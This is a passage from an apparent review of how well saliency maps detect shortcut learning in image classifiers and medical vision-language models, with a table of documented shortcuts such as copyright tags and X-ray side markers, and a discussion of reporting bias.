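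*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports that no method placed more than 22% of its importance inside the areas that radiologists had outlined in chest X-rays. The MedGemma model's attention was lower in the correct area than in randomly placed boxes. The same measures worked for ordinary X-ray classifiers, so the images did not cause the poor results.

The problem could lie in either the maps or the models. If a model answers mostly from the text, there is little reason to expect its map to favour the diseased area. In companion work, another medical model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the picture 99.1% of the time, which suggests that models can answer mostly from the text.

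Covering part of a picture gives a clearer result. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main lesion in 200 skin pictures and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model still gave one in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When told to describe the picture first, it declined to diagnose in 72% of cases.

A map can also pass such a test. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) presents a method that selects part of an X-ray as the basis for a model's answer. Covering the selected part lowered the probability of that answer much more than covering an equally large area elsewhere. This is good evidence that the method finds areas that affect the model's answers. But the test concerned medical findings, so it doesn't show that the method would expose a shortcut.

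### Corner tags and grey cubes

The best-confirmed discoveries resemble the corner tags of the artificial tests more than they resemble CLEVR-Hans:

| Shortcut | Closest artificial case | What pointed to it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag on horses | Corner tag | Saliency maps | Removing and adding the tag |
| Strips around aeroplanes | Corner tag | Clustered maps | Filling the strips differently |
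| Side markers on X-rays | Corner tag | Known differences between sources, then maps | Swapping the markers |
| Position of the patient | Between the two | Known differences between sources, then maps | Moving the collarbones |
| Sharpness and contrast of X-rays | Grey cube | Networks trained to detect these cues | Shown for the data, not for a diagnostic model |
| Recording conditions in TORGO | Grey cube | Results from another collection | Training on silence |

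The snow behind the wolves is an intermediate case, like the blurred background in the tests with planted shortcuts. Sharpness and contrast resemble the cube's grey colour because they affect the same pixels as the signs of disease. The staining patterns of particular laboratories, which Delzer and Bender mention as a shortcut in cancer detection, also affect those pixels.

Saliency maps show tags well and contrast poorly, so a collection of shortcuts found with maps will contain many tags even if contrast is the more common problem. Such a collection therefore doesn't establish that most real shortcuts are like tags. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* locates the shortcut regions outside the lungs in chest X-rays, but a cue that affects the lungs and the signs of disease equally would be hard to separate by location.

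### What case reports leave out

The horse tag shows that a saliency map can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, but not how often this happens. Ten published discoveries could come from eleven faulty classifiers, which would make the method excellent, or from a thousand, which would make it nearly useless. Researchers who see nothing unusual in the maps rarely have a reason to write a paper about it, so shortcuts that the maps miss may go unreported.

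False alarms go unreported in the same way. If a map highlights a marker and swapping the marker changes nothing, there is no striking result to report. The aeroplane strips are a rare published case of the opposite error, in which people inspected the maps and missed a shortcut. The shortcut came to light only because the same researchers later tried a better method.

Researchers could estimate both error rates by choosing a set of models trained on real data before looking at any maps, listing every feature the maps seem to highlight, and testing each one by changing it in the images. To count the misses, they would also have to test features the maps did not highlight and publish the results for every model, including those where they found nothing.
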